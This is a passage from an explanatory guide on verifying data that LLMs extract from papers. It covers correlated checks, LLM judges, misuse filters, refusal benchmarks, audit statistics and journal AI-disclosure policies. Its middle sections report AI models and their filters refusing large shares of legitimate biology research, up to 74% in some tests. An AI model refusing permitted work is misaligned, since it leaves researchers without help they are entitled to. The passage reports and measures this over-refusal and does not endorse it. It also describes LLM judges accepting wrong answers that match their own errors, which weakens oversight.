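A mistake in the paper could still go undetected. If the paper gave pH 9 for an experiment done at pH 10, both rows would match each other and the source. The group could find the error only by comparing the paper with other measurements or repeating the experiment.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose a group has two checks, and each misses 20% of errors. If they fail independently, an error gets past both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the second check adds nothing and 20% of errors still get through. In between, the share that gets through is

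m₁m₂ + r √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the failures. With both miss rates at 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16r, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent checks.

False alarms add up as well. If each check flags 10% of correct values and the false alarms are independent, a correct value escapes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the pair flags 19%. For 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong, the results are:

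| Checks | Errors that get through | Correct values flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10 | 95 |
| Two independent checks | 2 | About 181 |
| Two checks that fail and raise false alarms on the same cases | 10 | 95 |

The two independent checks together flag about 229 values. At three minutes each, a person would need about eleven and a half hours to review them, compared with under seven hours for a single check. Using both checks catches eight more errors, which is probably worth the extra time for a database that other groups will rely on, but probably not for a first look at the literature.

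The group could instead escalate a value only when both checks flag it. If the checks are independent, this cuts false alarms to 1% but misses 36% of errors, because an error gets through whenever either check misses it.

The group can't tell from two separate miss rates how often both checks miss the same error. To find out, it can plant 100 known errors and record which ones each check misses. If each misses 20, and 14 of those are the same errors, the second check misses 70% of the errors that get past the first, compared with 20% of all the planted errors. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as values from the wrong row, rather than easy ones like a misplaced decimal point, which almost any check will catch.

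### When the second check is another LLM

Many groups use a second LLM to judge the first one's output, because it is much cheaper than a person and can read free text. But the second model can share the first one's errors and accept a wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect by using each model as a judge to mark other models' answers. Judges gave less accurate models higher marks than they deserved, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own provider or family. Judges also marked down models more accurate than themselves. A laboratory that uses an older, cheaper model to check a newer one may therefore be flagging some of the newer model's correct answers as errors.

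Adding more judges helps less when their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found so much overlap in a panel of nine that it was worth about two independent judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so nine judges with r = 0.44 are worth 9 / 4.52, or about two. The best single judge did better than the panel's majority vote, since the weaker judges often made the same mistakes and outvoted it. Earlier work had found that a varied panel of small models could beat one large judge, so a laboratory would need to compare its panel with its best judge before paying for the whole panel.

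Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with specialised models sold for grading work against a list of criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. A specialised model from another company had correlated errors on six of the seven sets of graded items. Shared training data, unwritten grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, but the study's data weren't enough to tell which.

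A judge with known error rates can still be useful for estimating how many of the outputs are wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate instead of treating the judge's verdicts as the truth. In the simplest version of this idea, a judge flags a share T of errors and a share F of correct outputs. If e is the true error rate, the share it flags overall is

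q = Te + F(1 − e)

and therefore

e = (q − F) / (T − F)

If a judge with T = 80% and F = 10% flags 13.5% of the values in the database, the estimated error rate is 0.035 / 0.7 = 5%.

The formula works only if T and F are right for the model under test. Suppose the group measured T on errors from an older model, and the judge catches only half of the new model's errors because it shares the rest. If the true error rate is 5%, the judge flags 12% of values, and the formula estimates the error rate at 2.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pair of model and judge against answers known to be right. The need for these answers limits how much expert labelling a judge can save. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of expert-labelled answers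 needed by more than half.

A laboratory can have a second model extract the table from an image of the page without seeing the first model's answer, then use a script to compare the two results. This is more useful than asking the second model "Is 9.4 hours correct?", because it may simply agree. The two models could still make the same mistake. Checks that don't use an LLM, such as testing that half-lives fall as temperature rises, are less likely to share the models' errors.

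### Filters against misuse

Developers also put guardrails around their models, but mostly to prevent misuse, whereas the laboratory's checks are meant to keep wrong answers out. A misuse filter is meant to stop the model from helping someone cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon. It doesn't test accuracy, so it may block a question that the model would have answered correctly, and it will let a false melting point through because nobody can do much harm with one.

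Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how one such filter works. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, examine requests and outputs. When one of them detects restricted biology, the software sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model. To give people in other fields the model sooner, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it retrained the classifiers, which cut these transfers to Opus 5 by about 85% in its own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

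Chemists face restrictions too. Later that month Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would, for now, be limited to its Opus models.

Falling back to another model can make a laboratory's error estimates inaccurate. If the laboratory measured a 3% error rate for Fable 5, but Opus 5 answers a third of the real project's questions, the 3% applies only to the other two-thirds. The log should record which model wrote each answer.

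Anthropic argues for strict filters because beneficial and harmful work can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. The company says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else, with potentially catastrophic results. Some evidence suggests the concern is more than theoretical. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that the company disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

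When dangerous requests are rare, even a good filter will block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 5% of legitimate ones. It will block about 500 legitimate requests for every dangerous one. A developer may reasonably accept that if a single missed request could lead to many deaths. But the scientists whose work is blocked have good reason to ask how far the 5% could be reduced.

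### How often filters refuse legitimate research

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested both sides of this trade-off with 542 questions written by experts. A model should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144. They put every question to 52 models ten times, and a jury of three small LLMs decided whether most of the replies were refusals. The three agreed about 96% of the time. The non-profit SecureBio, which developed the benchmark, now repeats the test regularly and published early results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

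LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* used longer tasks. It tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine analyses adapted from published papers and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a developer's own result on the BioTIER questions.

| Test | System | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | Most of the 52 models | Under 2% |
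| Marshall and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% |
| Marshall and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% |
| SecureBio | Claude Opus 5.5 on October 29, 2026 | 62.7% |
| SecureBio | Claude Opus 5.5 on November 5, 2026 | 43.3% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam | 2.8% |
| LatchBio | 16 combinations of model and agent software | 7–74% |

The BioTIER rates probably overstate how often a model refuses ordinary biology questions. Ten of the 24 harmless topics, such as virology and biosafety, are deliberately close to dangerous ones, and the refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 clustered there. But real research is often close to dangerous topics too, which may be why models refused so many of LatchBio's routine tasks. For nearly every combination, the refusal rate was higher for routine tasks than for those with a concealed hazard, so the safeguards separated the two very poorly. None of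 these tests covers general chemistry.

Most of the refusals in LatchBio's test came from the developer's filter rather than the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused 4%.

Developers can reduce false refusals without giving up protection. Opus 5.5 began answering more of the harmless questions while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Between two runs in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous questions to refusing 73.5%, and its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. There is some trade-off, since the strictest models in the original test also refused harmless questions most often, but these changes suggest that many false refusals come from imprecise filters.

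Averages over all users can hide the problem. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions, a filter could interrupt all of their sessions and still trigger in fewer than 5% overall. Beam's report has a similar limitation. It compares Beam with models that refused at most 2.3% of harmless questions, so the comparison can't have included Opus 5.5 as SecureBio measured it.

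Scientists complain as much about unpredictability as about the refusals themselves. The bede.im blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September, Opus 5.5 refused to research a method for removing human cells from clinical samples so that laboratories can sequence the microbes in them. The older Opus 5 had answered with a report that an expert graded at 75%. This was a single question, but it fits SecureBio's measurements. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, whose colleagues helped build LatchBio's benchmark, described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

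Refusals can also bias a dataset. Suppose the group asks for data on 1,000 compounds, of which 100 are highly toxic, and the filter blocks 60 of the toxic ones. The database then has 940 compounds, of which about 4% are highly toxic instead of 10%. Any toxicity model built on it would start from the wrong base rate. The group should record each refusal as a missing value with a reason, and fill the gaps from the literature by hand.

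### Access for vetted researchers

Developers have mainly responded to these complaints by loosening the filters for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field versions of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. Life scientists can apply through the program to use the company's most capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

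Through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI offers its main models to vetted organisations for work such as vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching. GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI also pays the costs for selected developers and government partners working on pandemic preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

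OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Institutions in the programme get more detailed answers on topics with both good and harmful uses, but the filters still block anything connected with weapons.

The conditions for OpenAI's trusted access suit large institutions best. An applicant organisation has to prove its identity and show that the research fits its mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. These precautions are sensible because a vetted account would be valuable to the people the filters are meant to stop. A pharmaceutical company will already have most of these precautions in place, but a small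 laboratory may have to persuade its university to set them up.

In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user objects that scientists outside the major research centres receive blanket refusals. The user argues that this is especially harmful in countries such as Brazil, where access to software, reagents and computing is already unequal. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but the concern is reasonable, because access that depends on institutional paperwork will tend to favour researchers who already have the most support.

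Before applying for special access, a group can put 50 questions from its own planned work to the standard model and count the refusals and fallbacks. If there are only one or two, the group may not need special access. If it gets access, it should measure its error rate again, as it should after any change of model.

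## Combining the checks and recording the decision

The chemist's group now has a database of 1,000 amide half-lives, which an LLM extracted from 400 papers. The group wants to publish it, and has decided that it can accept an error rate of up to 2%. It goes through five steps:

1. **Pilot.** The model extracts one half-life from each of 200 other papers that came up in the same search. Chemists find 8 wrong values, or 4%, so the group expects about 40 errors in the database.
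2. **Source matching.** Software looks for each value in the cited paper, beside the right compound. This catches 28 of the 40 errors.
3. **Repeated extraction.** The model extracts every value five more times in new conversations, and a script flags any disagreement. This catches 6 of the remaining 12.
4. **Correction.** A chemist opens the paper for every flagged value and corrects the 34 wrong ones, which leaves 6 errors (0.6%).
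5. **Audit.** A second chemist checks 150 values drawn at random from the corrected database and finds none wrong.

The group corrected 34 values but can't be sure how many errors remain. The pilot's estimate of 40 errors would leave six, but its 95% interval runs from 2.0% to 7.7%, so there could have been as many as 77 errors, which would leave 43.

The audit doesn't depend on the pilot. By the rule of three, 150 clean values support an error rate below about 2%, which is the figure the group can publish. To support 0.6%, the group would need about 500 clean values, or about 350 if the claim covered only these 1,000 values and not later work with the same method.

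### When errors go together

The estimate of six remaining errors assumes that repeated extraction catches half of what source matching misses. It may catch far fewer if both checks tend to miss the same errors. In SORTEE's *ECR Asks* (2025), an interview published by a society for open science in ecology and evolution, Malgorzata Lagisz warns that an algorithm could easily mix up several experiments reported in one paper. Suppose most of the 12 missed errors are of this kind, and the model makes the same mistake every time. Source matching passes the wrong number because it appears in the paper, and repeated extraction passes it because every run returns the same number. If repeated extraction catches only one of the 12, 11 errors remain (1.1%), and an audit of 150 values has about a 17% chance of finding none of them.

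Errors can also cluster by paper. If the group had run its pilot on ten values from each of 20 papers, one confusing table could have caused several of the eight errors. A standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of values per paper and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same paper. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3 this is 3.7, so the 200 values would be worth about 54 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 1% to 13%. The audit avoids this problem because the chemist draws single values at random from the whole database.

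Neither check detects data that two papers share. If two papers reported the same hydrolysis experiment, they would look like independent agreement, and both values would match their sources. *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly* describes this problem in a cancer project, where one paper seemed to confirm another independently but had reused an earlier public dataset. Its remedy is a ledger that links each paper to its dataset and records possible overlap where the origin is uncertain.

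### When to stop checking

The group should decide when to stop sampling before it sees any results. Otherwise it could keep drawing new samples until one had no errors. If the true error rate were 2%, a single sample of 150 would have no errors about 5% of the time, but at least one of three such samples would have no errors about 14% of the time.

The rule in this example allows one audit of 150 values. If the chemist finds no errors, the group stops and publishes the database with the statement "below about 2%". If the chemist finds any, the group either reports the weaker bound (about 3.1% for one error) or checks every value by hand. A group that wants the option of a second audit after corrections should split the 5% risk between the two audits, and each then needs 183 values with no errors.

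This rule is so strict that the database has only a 38% chance of passing even if just six errors remain. An audit of 236 values that allows one error supports the same 2% limit, and the database with six errors would pass it 57% of the time. The extra 86 checks are probably worthwhile if the alternative is to recheck all 1,000 values.

### Results that should change the decision

A result is useful evidence if it would probably have been different had the value been wrong. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

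odds of an error afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if wrong / chance of the result if right)

The database starts with 40 wrong values and 960 right ones, so the odds that a value is wrong are 0.042. A wrong value passes source matching 30% of the time (12 of 40). If a right value passes 95% of the time, passing lowers the odds to 0.042 × 0.30 / 0.95 = 0.013, which is an error rate of 1.3% among the values that pass.

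Suppose that the model writes a persuasive explanation for 95% of its right values and 90% of its wrong ones. The error rate among values with a persuasive explanation is then 3.8%, compared with 4% overall, and this difference shouldn't affect the decision. Nor should the model's assurance that it checked its work, a confidence score untested on this task, or agreement from a second model that tends to make the same mistakes. A plausible account of the model's internal mechanism may help the group choose which values to check first, but it can't replace checking them.

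| Decision | Evidence that justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the output | Someone has checked this particular output without relying on the model | A chemist reads the original paper before planning a reaction around one half-life |
| Rely on it with a stated error rate | A random audit limits the error rate, and the conclusion would survive that many errors | The group publishes the database as "below about 2%" |
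| Use it only for ideas | Nobody knows the error rate, but someone can test each idea | The model suggests ten amides that may be unusually stable, and the group measures them |
| Reject it | The error rate is too high for the purpose, and correcting the output would cost more than doing the work again | The model misreads 9 of 30 half-lives from graphs, so a person reads the graphs |

The group can test whether a conclusion would survive errors in the data by adding errors to a copy. It replaces 20 random half-lives (2%) with values from the wrong rows, reruns the analysis, and repeats both steps a thousand times. It should then put all 20 errors in one family of amides, since real errors cluster. If the conclusion fails only in the second test, that family needs its own audit.

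### A record of choices

Suppose the group had also asked an LLM which amides to study, and had chosen two of the six families it suggested. In a typical disclosure, the group would name the model and say it helped with planning, but a reader couldn't tell which four families the group left out or why.

Under current disclosure rules, readers learn that researchers used AI but not which decisions it influenced, even though some researchers now use it to choose what to study. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those decisions. A record written after the results are in can leave out options that the group has forgotten or would now rather not mention.

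A review of 547 environmental science papers supports Trattner's diagnosis. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reports that the papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions the researchers accepted, rejected or revised. The network promotes its own recording protocol, so it has an interest in finding such a gap.

For the half-life database, a useful record could fit on two pages:

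| Item | What the group writes down |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, settings, search tools and dates of use |
| Prompts | The full extraction prompt, and every earlier version with the reason for changing it |
| Sources | The search terms, the 400 papers, the papers it excluded, and the passage behind each value |
| Sampled outputs | All the raw extractions, including the five repeats |
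| Checks | The pilot, both checks, the corrections, the audit and the stopping rule, with dates |
| Rejected alternatives | "Asked only for values at 25 °C; dropped because the model mislabelled other temperatures" |
| Person responsible | The chemist who accepted the database and can answer questions about it |

The last entry should name a person, even if an AI agent did most of the work. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that these agents can't be authors because they can't bear moral responsibility. The scientists who use them have to oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the research.

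The group doesn't need to keep every chat. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* calls complete logging neither practical nor necessary, but recommends publishing the exact prompt when readers can't evaluate the work without it. That applies to the extraction prompt, which shaped all 1,000 values, but not to a conversation about the title of the group's paper.

In *TRACE*, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) take a more formal approach based on how software teams manage shared code. Two of their five principles would help here. One is to separate producing a piece of work from accepting it. The other is to keep an error open until someone has confirmed that the correction worked throughout the project, so fixing one half-life isn't enough if the faulty prompt is still in use. Their software links each instruction to the resulting output, checks and acceptance. They have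 not yet tested whether the approach improves research, but plan a pilot study comparing teams with and without it.

### What journals and conferences require

Most of the rules still concern disclosure. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, part of the recommendations that many medical journals follow, tells authors to disclose whether and how they used AI, and tells editors to ask them about it. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, require more detail for the *American Journal of Political Science*. Authors must state each tool's name, provider and exact version (not just "ChatGPT"), the tasks it did, and who reviewed its output.

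Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* comes closer to a decision record. Authors who use AI in their research methods must describe that use reproducibly. When they use it to prepare a manuscript, Elsevier advises them to keep a separate record, which may include prompts, outputs and evidence of how they reviewed the text. Editors can ask to see this record. But none of these three policies explicitly calls for a record of the suggestions that researchers rejected.

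Some editors and scientists doubt that disclosure helps. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, points out that honest authors have to explain themselves while dishonest ones can leave the disclosure box unchecked, and that reviewers have to check the evidence either way. Turner reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* doesn't require AI disclosures. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that vague and demanding rules have led researchers to hide their AI use. Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose.

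By contrast, Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure. The two sides disagree more about help with writing than about cases like the half-life database, since even the cardiology journal expects authors to describe in their methods any AI used in the research itself. In its draft principles, the International Science Council (2026) similarly distinguishes minor assistance from AI that replaces a researcher's decisions. It also asks how AI may have influenced the results.

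The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has gone furthest beyond disclosure. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen to explain the work. The authors can use AI to make the slides, but not to give the talk.

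The video tests whether an author understands the paper, which a Lean proof or a disclosure can't show. It's weaker evidence that the result is correct, because someone can explain a false proof fluently. It's also a fairly lenient test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an LLM wrote and doesn't have to answer questions. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk". This rule partly conflicts with the STOC call for papers, which describes the written submission as the primary object of review. It could also harm good researchers who are poor speakers.

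Despite the rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years, though there might have been even more without the limit. If the 99 committee members divided the videos equally, watching each video once would take about six to eight hours per member.

Journals and conferences disagree most sharply about whether reviewers may use AI. The policy of BJPS (2026), a leading philosophy of science journal, forbids referees to share any part of a manuscript with AI or to use AI to prepare a report. STOC lets reviewers use LLMs and makes submissions public partly to avoid breaching confidentiality. A referee for both therefore has to check the rules each time.

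### When a hosted model changes or disappears

Recording a model's version doesn't guarantee that anyone can run that version again. AI Usage Cards' *Why AI transparency matters* gives the example of GPT-4-0314, which OpenAI offered only for a limited time. Default settings can also change while a model stays available under the same name.

This does little harm to the half-life database. A chemist in 2030 can check any value against the saved passage, even if the model no longer exists. The problem is more serious when the model's behaviour is the evidence, as in a study of how well LLMs read emotions. *Disclosure is not documentation* describes such a study, which recorded the model, the means and period of access, the prompts, repeated sessions and the raw data. Other researchers can reanalyse those data after the model has gone, but they can't test it with new prompts.

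A laboratory can detect changes in a hosted model by rerunning old prompts, but only if it knows how much the answers normally vary. It can measure this by running 100 prompts twice on the first day. If 4 answers differ between those runs and 25 differ six months later, the provider has probably changed something. The laboratory can also repeat part of the work with an open-weight model and archive a copy of it. Close agreement would show that the result doesn't depend on one company's service, although both models could still have made the same mistakes.

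### Questions for a reviewer

1. Which conclusions depend on the model's output, and would they survive without it?
2. Does the paper give the exact model version, dates, settings and prompts?
3. Did the researchers measure the error rate on a random sample of the same kind of case?
4. Is that sample large enough to support the error rate they state?
5. Did they audit the final data after making corrections, with a stopping rule they had set in advance?
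6. Did they measure how many errors get past all their checks together?
7. Would the main conclusion change if the remaining errors all fell in one group of cases?
8. What could the search, the approved sources or the model's refusals have left out?
9. Which of the model's suggestions did the researchers reject, and did they decide before seeing the results?
10. Can you trace five randomly chosen outputs to their sources without using the model?
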